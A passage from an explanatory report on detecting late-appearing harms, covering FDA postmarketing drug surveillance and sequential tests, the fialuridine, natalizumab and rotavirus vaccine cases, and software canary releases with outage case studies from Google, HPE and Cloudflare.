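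These times may depend partly on the regulator. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) looked at 560 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2019 and found that 23% had a safety action by the end of 2024. Among drugs with an action in their first five years, the median time to that action was 3.1 years for those approved before a 2007 law took effect and 1.8 years for those approved after. The law gave the FDA more power to monitor drugs and order studies. Faster detection is one plausible explanation for the drop, but a different mix of drugs is another, since the time to a first action did not change significantly across all drugs.

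Among drugs approved after October 2013, the first action took an estimated eight times as long to arrive for orphan drugs as for others, though the true ratio could be from 2 to 28. Few people take an orphan drug, so cases of harm probably accumulate slowly. For drugs that had a required safety study at approval, the first action took about a third as long as for drugs without one. Those studies may find harm sooner, or the FDA may order them mostly for drugs its staff already worry about.

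A higher count of safety events can also be good news, because a regulator that never checked would record none. Joseph Ross, one of Downing's co-authors, told The Hospitalist that the communications showed the FDA was "doing a good job of following newly approved drugs". The count also depends on what researchers include. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (2026) gives a rate of 69% for 52 cancer drugs, but that includes new entries in the ordinary "warnings and precautions" part of the label. Without those, the rate would be 23% at most.

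### Reports, required studies and insurance records

Post-marketing surveillance is the collection of safety data on drugs already on sale. In its oldest form, doctors and patients who suspect that a drug caused harm can report it to the manufacturer or the regulator, and analysts look for drugs with an unusually large share of reports about, say, liver failure. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, an international guideline requires manufacturers to pass on the most urgent reports within 15 days. The revised version, which ICH adopted in November 2025, also takes account of newer sources such as social media.

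The FDA receives about six million adverse event reports a year on the products it regulates, from drugs to cosmetics. In March 2026 it began replacing seven databases with one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports as they arrive instead of every quarter. Outside researchers can see the reports sooner, but the new system can't improve what people choose to report.

That is a serious limitation for late harms. A doctor will wonder about a new drug if a patient's liver fails a month after starting it, but has little reason to if a 70-year-old has a heart attack after five years on it. As Duijnhoven and colleagues note, voluntary reports can reveal rare effects but not common illnesses that take a long time to develop. Reports also do not show how many people took the drug without trouble, so nobody can calculate a risk from them alone. And attention has tended to concentrate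 on a drug's early years. Under a 2019 draft of the FDA's practices, described in Pink Sheet's *Postmarketing Safety* (2019), staff were to screen reports on new drugs weekly for three years. If a harm appears only after four years of treatment, no patient would have taken the drug long enough to develop it in that time.

Regulators can also order a company to run a study after approval. In the United States, the FDA may do this only if it finds that reports and its own database of health records will not answer the question. These studies often take years. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 70% of the unfinished ones were on schedule at the end of fiscal year 2024. But of the 316 studies that the FDA required in fiscal 2018, companies had completed 35% six years later, and another 24% were delayed. *Study: Most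 sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* (RAPS, 2026) reports completion for nearly nine in ten drugs, but this figure is not directly comparable because it counts drugs instead of individual studies and includes studies that companies had promised voluntarily.

Delays in safety studies matter most when regulators already suspected the danger being studied. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, gives the example of Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases. Four years after approval, its required safety study had enrolled only 21 of a planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA was identifying dozens of possible or probable cases of liver damage through other sources.

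The third source is records collected for other purposes. Sentinel, the FDA's database, draws mainly on insurance claims, which show what medicines people collected and what doctors later treated them for. Analysts can compare users of a drug with similar people who take something else, without waiting for anyone to suspect a link. The Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025) reports that the database covers over 1.3 billion person-years across 371 million patient identifiers.

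That is a lot of exposure, but it averages only about 3.5 years per identifier. People in the United States often change insurers, which can split their records in two. Some people have much longer histories, and nearly 129 million were still adding data in April 2024. But the chance of detecting a harm that begins in the fifth year of treatment depends on the minority whose records extend that long.

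Sentinel also can't assess a new drug until enough people have taken it. Between 2022 and 2024, the FDA planned Sentinel studies for 12 drugs at the time of their approval. For seven of them, analysts were still checking whether enough people had started treatment. Insurance claims also lack details such as test results. A review cited by the Sentinel System (2024) found that the FDA had judged the claims system insufficient for 197 of 330 safety concerns between 2016 and 2021, often because such details were missing. The FDA has since linked claims to fuller medical records for more than 25 million people.

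Sentinel has nonetheless influenced decisions. According to minutes in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), it has run 784 analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 label changes, four safety communications and one withdrawal. Most of these analyses examine a harm specified in advance. The FDA has also begun routine searches without a specified harm, covering eight products by December 2025. The Sentinel Operations Center reports that these searches mostly found what the clinical trials had already shown. Two raised alerts, and the FDA closed both after an initial review.

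### Checking repeatedly without extra false alarms

People who monitor a new product want to test for harm every week or month as data arrive, but each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. A single test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of flagging a harmless drug. If analysts test the growing data five times at that level, the chance rises to about 14%. With twenty tests it is about 25%, and if they never stop testing, a false alarm is certain.

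Sequential tests solve this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%. Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published one in 2011, called the maximised sequential probability ratio test, and US analysts have used the method to monitor new vaccines week by week. The analysts first work out from past records how many cases of an illness, μ, they would expect among users by now if the product were harmless. If the observed number, *c*, is larger, they calculate:

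*c* × ln(*c*/μ) − (*c* − μ)

The result measures how much better an increased risk explains the data than chance does. It is zero when *c* equals μ and grows as the gap widens. The analysts set a threshold in advance, based on how long they plan to keep watching, and raise an alarm if the result reaches it. If they plan to stop once the expected number of cases reaches 20, the threshold is about 3.63. The table compares this with a single test at the 5% level.

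| Expected cases so far | Cases needed for an alarm, single test | Cases needed for an alarm, sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 | 13 |
| 10 | 16 | 20 |
| 20 | 29 | 34 |

The analysts need a few more cases than they would for a single test, but they can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If a drug triples the risk of an illness, they will probably detect the increase long before the planned end. The method depends on a good estimate of μ. If past records understate how common the illness is, even a harmless drug will eventually set off a false alarm.

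Late harms are even harder to detect, because most of the early exposure to a new drug comes from people who have recently started it. Suppose that equal numbers of patients start a drug each month and nobody stops. Four years after launch, only about 6% of patient-years come from people beyond their third year of treatment. If the drug triples the risk of an illness from the fourth year onwards, total cases rise by only about 12%. Analysts who expected 20 cases would see 22 or 23, far short of the 34 they need. A separate count for long-term users would show about four cases where one was expected. That is too few to raise an alarm yet, but the threefold excess would be visible, and the evidence would strengthen as more patients passed the three-year mark.

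### One main trial instead of two

In February 2026 the FDA announced that it would normally expect one sound main trial, together with supporting evidence, before approving a drug, instead of the traditional two trials (Prasad and Makary, 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). The usual argument for two trials is that they make a useless drug less likely to appear to work. The chance of that is 250 in 10,000 with one trial and 6 in 10,000 with two. Prasad and Martin Makary, who was the FDA's commissioner at the time, answered that biological evidence now gives other ways to catch such errors, that two badly designed trials can both mislead, and that the FDA can still ask for a second trial where it sees a need.

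Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that the number of studies behind each new drug has fallen steadily since 2016. By 2024, the FDA was approving more than two-thirds of new drugs based on a single study, according to KFF Health News' *Many New Drugs Were Approved After Just One Study, Analysis Finds* (2026).

The change doesn't alter E1's patient numbers, but dropping a second trial means fewer patients in the safety record. If a company would have run two trials with 750 people on the drug in each and now runs one, the highest risk compatible with seeing no cases doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. An industry source quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* worried most about conditions such as diabetes, where very large numbers of people take a drug and even one big trial may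 not show all its risks. A second trial of the same length would do little to reveal harms that begin after both have ended. Prasad and Makary tied the new policy to an effort to collect better data on all drugs and devices after approval. That increases reliance on post-approval studies, and a quarter of those required in 2018 were running late six years later.

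## Why did some drugs pass early trials and harm people later?

Fialuridine, natalizumab and the first rotavirus vaccine all passed early trials and later harmed people. Fialuridine used up a reserve inside patients' cells over two to three months. Natalizumab allowed a brain infection that mostly appeared after two years of treatment. The vaccine caused a bowel obstruction within about two weeks of a dose, but in so few infants that the cases in the first trials could have been due to chance.

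### Fialuridine: damage that outlasted the drug

Hepatitis B is a virus that can live in the liver for decades and cause cirrhosis or cancer. In the early 1990s the only approved treatment, interferon, had to be injected and worked in about a third of patients. Fialuridine could be taken by mouth, and in 1992 doctors at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave it to 24 patients for 28 days. At the three highest doses it cut the amount of virus in the blood by 70 to 95%, with mild side effects, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), an independent inquiry commissioned by the US government. The doctors had wanted a longer course but had too little long-term animal data to support one. The virus returned in most patients after treatment ended, which seemed a good reason to treat them for longer.

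A 24-week trial of fialuridine began in March 1993. Ten patients who had taken the drug the year before started within a month of one another, and five more started in June. McKenzie, Fried and colleagues (1995) report in *Hepatic failure and lactic acidosis due to fialuridine (FIAU)* that the doctors examined patients and tested their blood every one to two weeks. For eight weeks the side effects were mild. Then nausea and cramps grew worse, and by mid-June three patients had stopped taking the drug. On 22 June the doctors reviewed the trial with the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, and decided to continue for another week, partly because the virus had become undetectable in six of the first ten patients.

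Three days later, in the trial's thirteenth week, a patient who had stopped taking fialuridine 17 days earlier went to hospital with liver failure and a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in his blood. The doctors ended the trial the next day, but six more patients developed severe damage over the following weeks. Five of the seven died, and the other two survived only because they received liver transplants. The remaining three of the first ten had milder damage. The five who had started in June had taken the drug for less than a month and had no symptoms.

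The damage was to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy. They carry their own DNA, separate from the DNA in the cell's nucleus, and fialuridine interferes with it in stages:

1. Fialuridine resembles thymidine, one of the building blocks of DNA. A transport protein carries it into human mitochondria, where enzymes convert it into a form that the cell can use.
2. The enzyme that copies mitochondrial DNA builds fialuridine into the new strands. Most similar drugs end the strand at that point, and the cell can sometimes clip them off. Fialuridine lets the strand continue, so it ends up in the middle, where the cell cannot remove it.
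3. Where several molecules of fialuridine sit side by side, the copying enzyme stalls, as laboratory experiments in *Fialuridine and its metabolites inhibit DNA polymerase gamma* (1996) found. The cell makes fewer and fewer sound copies.
4. The cell still works while enough good copies remain. When too few are left, it has to make energy without oxygen, which produces lactic acid, and fat collects in the liver.

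The pharmacologist Yung-Chi Cheng, whom Thompson interviewed for *The Cure that Killed*, attributed the delay to this loss of DNA. A cell contains hundreds of mitochondria, and it takes time to disable enough of them. Cheng also suggested that patients kept getting worse after they stopped taking fialuridine because of the drug's position inside the strand. Experiments on cells support the timing. *The utility of a differentiated preclinical liver model, HepaRG cells* (Jolly, Douglas and colleagues, 2020) reports that when human liver-type cells were exposed to fialuridine, damage to the mitochondria was detectable only after two weeks. But loss of DNA may not be the whole mechanism, because one group found that fialuridine could raise lactic acid in cell cultures without slowing the copying of mitochondrial DNA.

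Total dose alone does not explain who fell ill. One man took 1,353 mg during the 28-day trial and had little more than mild nausea, but he died after taking the drug again in 1993. Two other patients died after taking totals of 666 mg and 762 mg across both trials, mostly over two to three months in 1993. The Institute of Medicine could not separate the effects of total dose, length of treatment and taking the drug a second time, because all the patients with severe damage had taken it before.

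### Why the blood tests gave little warning

Doctors usually look for liver damage by measuring enzymes that leak into the blood when liver cells die. Fialuridine starved the cells of energy but at first killed few of them, so little leaked out. In the seven patients with severe damage, the main enzyme rose on average to less than twice its starting level. One man's level fell during treatment from about 140 units to 59. On the day the trial ended he had no new complaints and his liver was working well, but he died 20 days later.

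Even a large rise in liver enzymes would have been hard to interpret. When a hepatitis B treatment works, infected liver cells die and the enzymes rise for a while, which doctors call a flare. In the 28-day trial, eight of the nine patients whose virus became undetectable had a flare. The NIH doctors agreed with Eli Lilly and the FDA not to set a rule for reducing the dose when the enzymes rose, because such a rule might have stopped a treatment that was working.

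Liver biopsies might have given an earlier sign. All three patients with milder damage had fat in their liver cells, although their enzymes had fallen or stayed low. But a biopsy carries some risk, and the doctors had decided against repeating biopsies after the 28-day trial because they expected to learn little. They might have been right. A biopsy of one patient two months after that trial showed only a small amount of fat, yet he died of fialuridine poisoning two months later.

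### The dispute over earlier deaths

That patient, known as 4D, was a 59-year-old man who finished his 28-day course in September 1992. He fell ill in October, had his gallbladder removed against the advice of the NIH doctors, and died in January 1993 with lactic acidosis and organ failure. The doctors attributed his death to complications of the operation, but the Institute of Medicine later identified it as the first unequivocal death from fialuridine.

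Patient 4D died within the trial's planned six months of follow-up, so longer follow-up would not have helped in his case. The cause of his death was hard to work out. The NIH doctors discussed it with the FDA and told the next trial's patients about it. When another patient developed lactic acidosis in June 1993, the doctors remembered 4D and stopped the trial within a day.

Patients had also died after an earlier trial, in which doctors gave fialuridine for 14 days to patients with HIV, most of whom also had hepatitis B. Of the four who took a second course, three died within six months of their last dose and the other was hospitalized with an inflamed pancreas. An FDA task force reviewed the early trials in November 1993. It counted every liver or pancreas problem within six months as a possible effect of the drug, as well as every case in which liver enzymes had more than tripled. Enzymes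 had risen that much in about 29% of 79 patients. The task force concluded that the combined data should have given the investigators and the FDA some understanding of the danger.

Public Citizen (1993), an American consumer group, went further and argued that the early results should have stopped testing. It pointed to monkeys with raised liver enzymes, including one with a level more than 30 times normal, and to a study of healthy volunteers that Eli Lilly began in March 1993. One volunteer's liver enzymes rose sharply after two 5 mg doses, and he spent four weeks in hospital. He did not have hepatitis, so the rise could not have been a flare of the disease. According to Public Citizen, the company did not report his case to the FDA until late July, after three patients in the NIH trial had died.

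The Institute of Medicine rejected most of this. The fatal poisoning had barely raised liver enzymes, so stopping because of high enzymes would have been based on a mistaken inference. The volunteer had no symptoms, and earlier patients had tolerated 10 to 100 times his total dose. Another volunteer's enzymes returned to normal even though he took three more doses. Blaming a drug for every death during its trials would also rule out many useful medicines, because patients with AIDS or cancer often die during trials. The Institute compared the deaths in each trial with the number expected from the patients' illnesses. It found convincing evidence of harm only in the final trial, where all the deaths occurred after the trial had ended.

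Its argument holds for patient 4D taken alone. If 2 to 4% of hepatitis B patients die each year, the chance of at least one death among 24 patients in six months is between 21% and 38%. The argument is weaker for the four patients who took a second course. The Institute of Medicine assumed that 10 to 20% of the HIV patients would die each year. At that rate, the chance of three or more deaths among four patients in six months is below 0.5%. Singling out those four after the fact makes the evidence look stronger than it is, and each had other illnesses or medicines that could explain what happened. The investigators also knew of only two of the three deaths when the 1993 trial began, because the third occurred after that patient's follow-up ended. Two deaths among four would still have been unusual, with a probability of roughly 1 to 6%. The new trial was also about to give a second course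 to people who had already had one.

An NIH panel called the 1993 deaths "an unavoidable accident", while the FDA formally warned the investigators and companies that they had broken reporting and protocol rules (BioCentury, *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU*, 1994). The earlier cases probably did not justify abandoning a drug that seemed to work so well, but they did give the doctors a reason to start the next trial more slowly.

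### What would have limited the harm

Adding patients to a 28-day course would have been a poor substitute for treating them longer, since most of those who took the short course showed no clear poisoning. Longer animal studies also missed the danger. Xu, Nishimura and colleagues (2014) note in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice* that mice and dogs had taken high doses for 90 days without significant damage. Their explanation is that mouse mitochondria seem to lack the transport protein that lets fialuridine into human mitochondria.

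Woodchucks, which carry a virus similar to hepatitis B, would have been a better choice if the study had run long enough. Researchers treated some for 28 days in the winter before the fatal trial. They found fat in the livers of two of the six animals on the higher dose, but also in one that received no drug, so they could not draw a conclusion. In 1994 they gave the same daily dose for 12 weeks. The animals showed no clear harm after four weeks, but every treated animal died or had to be put down between days 78 and 111. The Institute of Medicine doubted that woodchucks could become a routine test animal, because they breed only once a year and wild ones often have rabies.

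The most practical change would have been to stagger when patients started the drug. The first ten already knew the NIH team and could start quickly, so they enrolled "without the usual built-in delay for the observation of toxicity", as the Institute of Medicine put it. By the time the first of them collapsed, the others had taken the drug for at least nine weeks. (A later section gives a formula for how many units have been exposed when the first warning arrives.) Suppose the doctors had started three patients and waited four months before treating anyone else. Seven of the ten long-term patients suffered severe damage, so the chance of at least one case among three would have been about 97%. On average, two people would have been severely harmed instead of seven.

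Waiting would have done the other patients little harm. Public Citizen cites a study in which 86% of people with this form of hepatitis B were alive five years later, so few of them needed an untested drug within months. But spacing out patients protects only those who start later, so the first three would have faced the same danger. The Institute of Medicine recommended that, before a long trial, investigators consider whether they have enough evidence to enrol many patients at once. It also recommended at least six months of follow-up for drugs that may alter DNA, but doubted that any of its proposals would have changed the outcome much.

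### Natalizumab: an infection after two years

Natalizumab treats multiple sclerosis, a disease in which immune cells attack the brain and spinal cord. The drug blocks those cells from moving out of the bloodstream into the brain. The FDA approved it in November 2004 based on one-year results from two trials planned to last two years. About 1,200 of the 2,100 patients in the trials received natalizumab. The ICH E1 guideline asks for 100 patients treated for one year, so the company had roughly twelve times that number.

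In February 2005, Biogen and Elan suspended sales of natalizumab because two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection. It is caused by the JC virus, which about half of adults carry without harm. The drug reduces the number of immune cells in the brain, so the virus can multiply there. The two patients had received 28 and 37 doses, one every four weeks, so both had been on the drug for more than two years. Even if the trials had run their full planned length, they would have ended before these infections were found.

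Doctors then found a third case in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder for which companies were also testing the drug. He had died in 2003 after eight doses, and his doctors had mistaken the infection for a brain tumour. His case, like patient 4D's, came before the decision, but nobody recognised it as a warning. Tarek Yousry and colleagues then examined more than 3,000 people who had taken natalizumab in trials for an average of about 18 months. They found no further confirmed cases and estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000.

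An average over 18 months hides how the risk changes with time. The drug's US label now gives separate figures for each two-year period. These are for patients who have antibodies to the JC virus and have not previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system:

| Time on natalizumab | PML cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|
| 1 to 24 months | fewer than 1 |
| 25 to 48 months | 2 |
| 49 to 72 months | 4 |
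| 73 to 96 months | 2 |

The label gives a risk of about 1 in 10,000 for patients without the antibodies. The fall after six years may mean the most susceptible patients have already become ill or stopped treatment.

A four-year trial would probably have caught the problem. If half of 1,200 patients on natalizumab had the antibodies and all stayed on the drug, the label's figures imply one or two cases and a 70 to 80% chance of at least one. For a 95% chance of seeing a case within two years, the companies would have needed at least 3,000 patients with the antibodies, or about 6,000 in all. No test for the antibodies was in use at the time, so they could not have enrolled only the people at risk.

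Waiting three more years would have left patients with more relapses, which can cause permanent disability. Natalizumab cut relapses by about two-thirds compared with a placebo, while the older drugs cut them by about a third. The FDA allowed natalizumab back on sale in June 2006 under a monitoring programme that US doctors, infusion centres and patients must all join. Doctors check each patient for signs of infection three and six months after the first dose, then every six months until at least six months after treatment ends, because PML has appeared in people who had no sign of it when they stopped. Since 2012, doctors have also been able to test for the antibodies and move patients at higher risk to another drug before the most dangerous years.

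### Rotavirus vaccines: larger trials instead of longer ones

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in young children. Within a year, the US system for reporting vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of intussusception, a condition in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Without prompt treatment, it can kill an infant. Health officials suspended use of the vaccine in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it that October.

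The harm appeared quickly in each affected child. Trudy Murphy and colleagues compared 429 infants who had the obstruction with healthy infants, and found that the risk was more than 20 times higher than normal from 3 to 14 days after the first dose. Later estimates put the extra risk at about 1 in 10,000 vaccinated infants. The failure was rare, and it looked late only because doctors had to vaccinate a great many infants before they could see a pattern.

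In the trials before licensing, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had an intussusception, compared with one of about 4,600 who received a placebo. But some infants get the condition without the vaccine, and even if the vaccine had no effect, at least five of the six cases would be in the vaccinated group nearly 40% of the time. The label listed the condition as a possible side effect. Following the same infants for another five years would only have added cases unrelated to the vaccine.

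The makers of the next two vaccines therefore ran much larger trials:

| Vaccine | Infants vaccinated | Infants given placebo | Main period of watching | Cases, vaccine and placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RotaTeq (Merck) | about 34,000 | about 34,000 | 42 days after each dose | 6 and 5 |
| Rotarix (GlaxoSmithKline) | about 31,700 | about 31,600 | 31 days after each dose | 6 and 7 |

By the rule of three, a trial needs about 30,000 vaccinated infants for a 95% chance of including at least one case of a 1-in-10,000 harm, so both trials were just large enough. A single case would prove little when a placebo group has five or more, but the timing of cases can help show whether the vaccine caused them. If RotaTeq had been as dangerous as RotaShield, about four cases would have occurred between days 3 and 14 after the first dose, compared with about half a case at the placebo rate. None of the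 infants who received RotaTeq had intussusception in the six weeks after the first dose.

These trials enrolled more than 130,000 infants in total. The United States had no rotavirus vaccine from October 1999 until February 2006. Each year during that period, rotavirus hospitalized more than 50,000 American children and killed several hundred thousand children worldwide, mostly in poor countries. By comparison, giving a vaccine with RotaShield's risk to all of the roughly four million children born in the United States each year would have caused about 400 obstructions annually.

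Even trials of this size were too small to detect some rare harms. After millions of infants had received the new vaccines, researchers found that both carry a small risk of intussusception, between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 100,000. Among 34,000 infants, that risk would produce between about a third of a case and two cases, too few to stand out. A trial would need several hundred thousand infants to measure so small a risk. Health officials judged that the vaccines prevented far more harm than they caused.

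## How long is a partial software release watched, and what does it miss?

Software companies also try new versions on a small share of users or a few machines first, but they watch them for minutes, hours or days instead of months or years. Engineers compare the results with the rest of the service. They call this a canary release, after the caged birds that miners once carried to detect poisonous gas. It catches many faults quickly, while few users are affected, but it can miss a fault that appears only after the trial ends, or one that needs conditions that do not arise during it.

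### How a canary release works

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's advice on running large services, describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Engineers install the new version on a small part of the service, the canary. The rest of the service keeps the old version and acts as the control.
2. They send the canary a small share of the traffic, say 5%.
3. Monitoring software records the same measurements for both groups, such as the share of requests that fail and the time each request takes.
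4. If the canary does clearly worse, the engineers or an automatic tool roll it back, which means returning its traffic to the old version. If the results are similar, the new version gets more traffic until it has replaced the old one.

In Google's example, a new version fails on 20% of requests. If a canary running that version takes 5% of the traffic, the overall error rate is 20% × 5% = 1%, compared with 20% if the version were installed everywhere at once. A 1% error rate can look like ordinary noise on a graph of the whole service, so engineers have to count errors separately for each version.

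The two versions need to run at the same time. If a team replaced the whole service on a Monday and compared it with the weekend before, it could not separate the effect of the new version from the change in usage. Running them together mostly solves this, but the versions often share databases and networks. If the canary overloads a shared database, both groups slow down and the comparison may show no difference. Google therefore recommends also checking the service against fixed targets.

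### Choosing the length

Google's guidance gives no standard length for a canary, but recommends starting from how often a team releases. A team that releases weekly has time for a fairly long canary, but one that releases daily can't watch each version for a week unless it runs several canaries at once. Google strongly advises against that, because overlapping canaries can distort one another's results and are hard to keep track of in an emergency. If a team releases 20 times a day and runs one canary at a time, each can last at most 72 minutes.

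This cap does not depend on how long a fault takes to appear. The leaking server in the first section crashes after 400 hours, but a canary has to end within 24 hours if the team releases daily and within 168 hours if it releases weekly. Each release also restarts the program, so frequent releases can hide the leak just as the server's weekly restarts did.

Within the cap, the canary must run long enough to receive a representative sample of requests, and how long that takes depends on traffic. If a service handles 1,000 requests a second and sends 5% of them to the canary, the canary receives 15,000 requests in five minutes. If none fails, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.02% on the failure rate. A service that handles one request a second and sends the same share to the canary would need about three and a half days to reach 15,000.

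A canary also needs more traffic when requests are more varied. If one request in 10,000 is of an unusual type, a canary with 15,000 requests has a 22% chance of receiving none of that type.

Many performance faults appear only under heavy load, so a canary that runs overnight may miss them. The length also depends on what engineers measure, because failed requests show up almost immediately, while a growing queue of unfinished work may take longer to stand out. A canary for a service that encodes videos has to last at least as long as one encoding job. Engineers also have to avoid measurements that cover a longer period than the canary. If a team judges a 30-minute canary by errors per hour, the figure includes errors from before the canary began.

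Google acknowledges that these requirements can conflict, and suggests that teams eventually set the length from their record of past canaries instead of from imagined worst cases. That works for faults that canaries catch. But a release with a fault that took three weeks to appear would have passed its canary, so the record would count it as a success. Teams that use this method should correct the record after each late failure.

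### Automated verdicts

Google changes its systems too often for people to compare every canary by eye. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a shared tool that was evaluating hundreds of thousands of changes a day. A release program sets up the canary, specifies which machines belong to each group, and requests a verdict from the tool. The tool then runs a series of checks, each using a statistical test to determine whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control on one measurement, such as the crash rate. If any check fails, the canary normally fails, and the release program can pause, roll back or call an engineer.

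If nobody sets an end time, the tool sets one automatically, balancing the delay against the need for data. In practice it needs at least five minutes of data. The leaking server loses less than 2 MB in that time, too little to notice out of 8,000 MB. A memory check could even favour the faulty version. The canary has just started, while the control machines may have spent days filling their caches, so the canary may well use less memory at first despite its leak. For a fair comparison, engineers would have to restart some of the control machines when the canary starts.

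Canary and control often differ for harmless reasons, so the tool learns which checks usually fail for a given program and ignores those failures. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a release the tool has rejected, the tool eventually treats the bad behaviour as normal and lets the release through. Some engineers have also ignored correct warnings and released broken versions, often because they did not trust a complicated tool.

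The tool is also limited to comparing versions with each other. Suppose a check allows the canary to use up to 5% more memory than the control, and each weekly release uses 1% more than the last. Every release passes, but after a year the program uses 68% more memory than it did at the start.

Davidovič and Beyer estimate that the tool has probably prevented hundreds of outages serious enough to need a formal review. They also report that teams without it have noticeably more such outages, though those teams may differ in other ways. The developers considered a more direct test, deliberately ignoring some of the tool's warnings, but decided against it because so many factors affect the size of an outage that they did not expect a clear answer. Instead, they study large outages that the tool failed to prevent and look for features that would have caught them.

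### Drives that failed at 32,768 hours

In November 2019 a supplier warned Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which sells servers and storage systems, about a fault in some of its solid-state drives. HPE (2019) told customers that the drives would fail after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months, and that neither the drives nor their data would be recoverable.

The drives may have failed at 32,768 hours because a counter overflowed. Programs often store a whole number in 16 binary digits, with one digit for the sign, so the largest possible value is 2^15 − 1 = 32,767. If a drive counts its hours this way, the counter overflows at hour 32,768 and typically jumps to −32,768, which the rest of the program may be unable to handle. The Register's *Gospel according to HPE* (2019) suggested this explanation at the time. HPE's statement to the outlet mentioned only a defect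 in the firmware, the software built into the drive.

Companies spread important data over several drives so that they can replace one that fails without losing anything. This works only if the drives fail at different times. But drives that start work on the same day reach hour 32,768 together, like the counters in the Boeing 787, and HPE warned that such drives would probably fail almost simultaneously.

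A longer trial would have had to run for almost four years to find the fault, which is too long to hold back a new drive. Adding drives to a shorter trial would not have helped. The manufacturer could have looked for counters that can overflow, or started a test drive's counter close to its limit (a later section covers such tests). Customers could have reduced the damage by mixing drives of different ages. If two drives went into service a month apart, the customer would have a month after the first failed to update or replace the second.

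Once HPE knew that the drives failed at exactly 32,768 hours, it could work out which ones were still safe. Its bulletin listed 20 products, and HPE scheduled the repair for 12 of them in December because those drives could not reach 32,768 hours before then.

In February 2020 HPE learned of another fault, which destroyed certain drives at 40,000 hours, or about four and a half years. It calculated from shipping dates that, with one exception, the affected drives could not fail before October. According to The Stack, Dell traced the fault to a check whose maximum value was off by one. The Stack also describes an outage at the website Hacker News in July 2022, more than two years after the repair became available, when the site's main server failed and then its backup. Users suspected the 40,000-hour fault, which would explain the timing, but nobody appears to have confirmed it.

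BugZero, a database of product defects, lists a later HPE notice about an unrelated fault that can make data inaccessible at 70,000 hours, or almost eight years.

### Code that had never run

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 began in code that Google had started releasing region by region on 29 May. Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reproduces Google's full incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The code added a quota check to Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's cloud services has permission and stays within its quota. The release caused no trouble because the faulty part would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody had made one yet.

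On 12 June, a policy change of that kind entered the system with some fields blank by mistake. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. In every region, Service Control tried to use the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again.

Another two weeks of watching without such a policy change would have found nothing. Exposure to this fault is measured by how many times the faulty code ran, and it never ran between 29 May and the outage. A slower release might have limited the damage by luck, since regions still on the old version when the policy arrived would presumably have kept working.

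The most direct remedy would have been to run the new code during the trial, for example by giving a test copy of Service Control a policy with blank fields. Google also blamed the lack of a feature flag, a switch that lets engineers turn on new code for a few projects or regions at a time. It said that with a flag, it would have caught the fault in staging, where software is tested before live use. Google had installed the code gradually, and a flag would have let it turn the code on gradually too. It also promised to spread global data in steps and to let requests through when one of Service Control's checks breaks down.

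Congdon (2025), in *When Red Buttons Aren't Enough*, thought the team might have assumed that the regional release had tested the code, when the code had never run. Artificial traffic can help. According to Google, it is good at exercising many parts of a program but poor at reproducing the varied conditions of a live system. A canary with real traffic meets those conditions but is worse at exercising many parts of the program, so a team has good reason to use both.

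### A file that outgrew its limit

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps protect them from attack. One of its tools estimates whether each request comes from a person or a bot. It uses a file of "features", the traits that its machine-learning model considers. Every five minutes, a database query produced a new version of this file, which went to all of Cloudflare's machines. The software that read the file had a fixed limit of 200 features, which seemed generous because the file normally contained about 60.

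At 11:05 on 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on the database (Cloudflare, 2025). The query then began returning duplicate rows, which pushed the file past 200 features. The newer version of Cloudflare's software crashed when it read the file, and customers' websites began to show errors at 11:28.

At first the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so the query produced a good file or a bad one depending on which part of the database it used. The pattern led them to suspect an attack. Most traffic did not return to normal until 14:30, three hours after the first errors.

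As with the Kinesis thread limit, a longer watch at the usual size would have found nothing. But the software failed as soon as it read a bad file, so a canary of a few minutes would probably have been enough if Cloudflare had sent each new file to a few machines first. Engineers could also have found the fault before any release by giving a test machine a file with 201 features.

Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes how the company already released new software versions gradually, first to employees and then to growing percentages of customers, with automatic rollback if something went wrong. Configuration changes, which alter the settings and data that the software uses, skipped these steps and reached the whole network in seconds. On 5 December another such change disrupted 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

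Speed mattered because attackers change their methods quickly, and the December change was part of an effort to protect customers from a newly discovered weakness in popular web software. But each features file was already five minutes old by the time the next one replaced it, so a short canary would have done little harm.

By May 2026 Cloudflare was releasing most of its internal configuration changes gradually, with automatic rollback. If a machine cannot read a new file, it now keeps using the last good one. The company expects that a repeat of the November fault would affect no more than a small percentage of traffic.

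### Software ageing and soak tests
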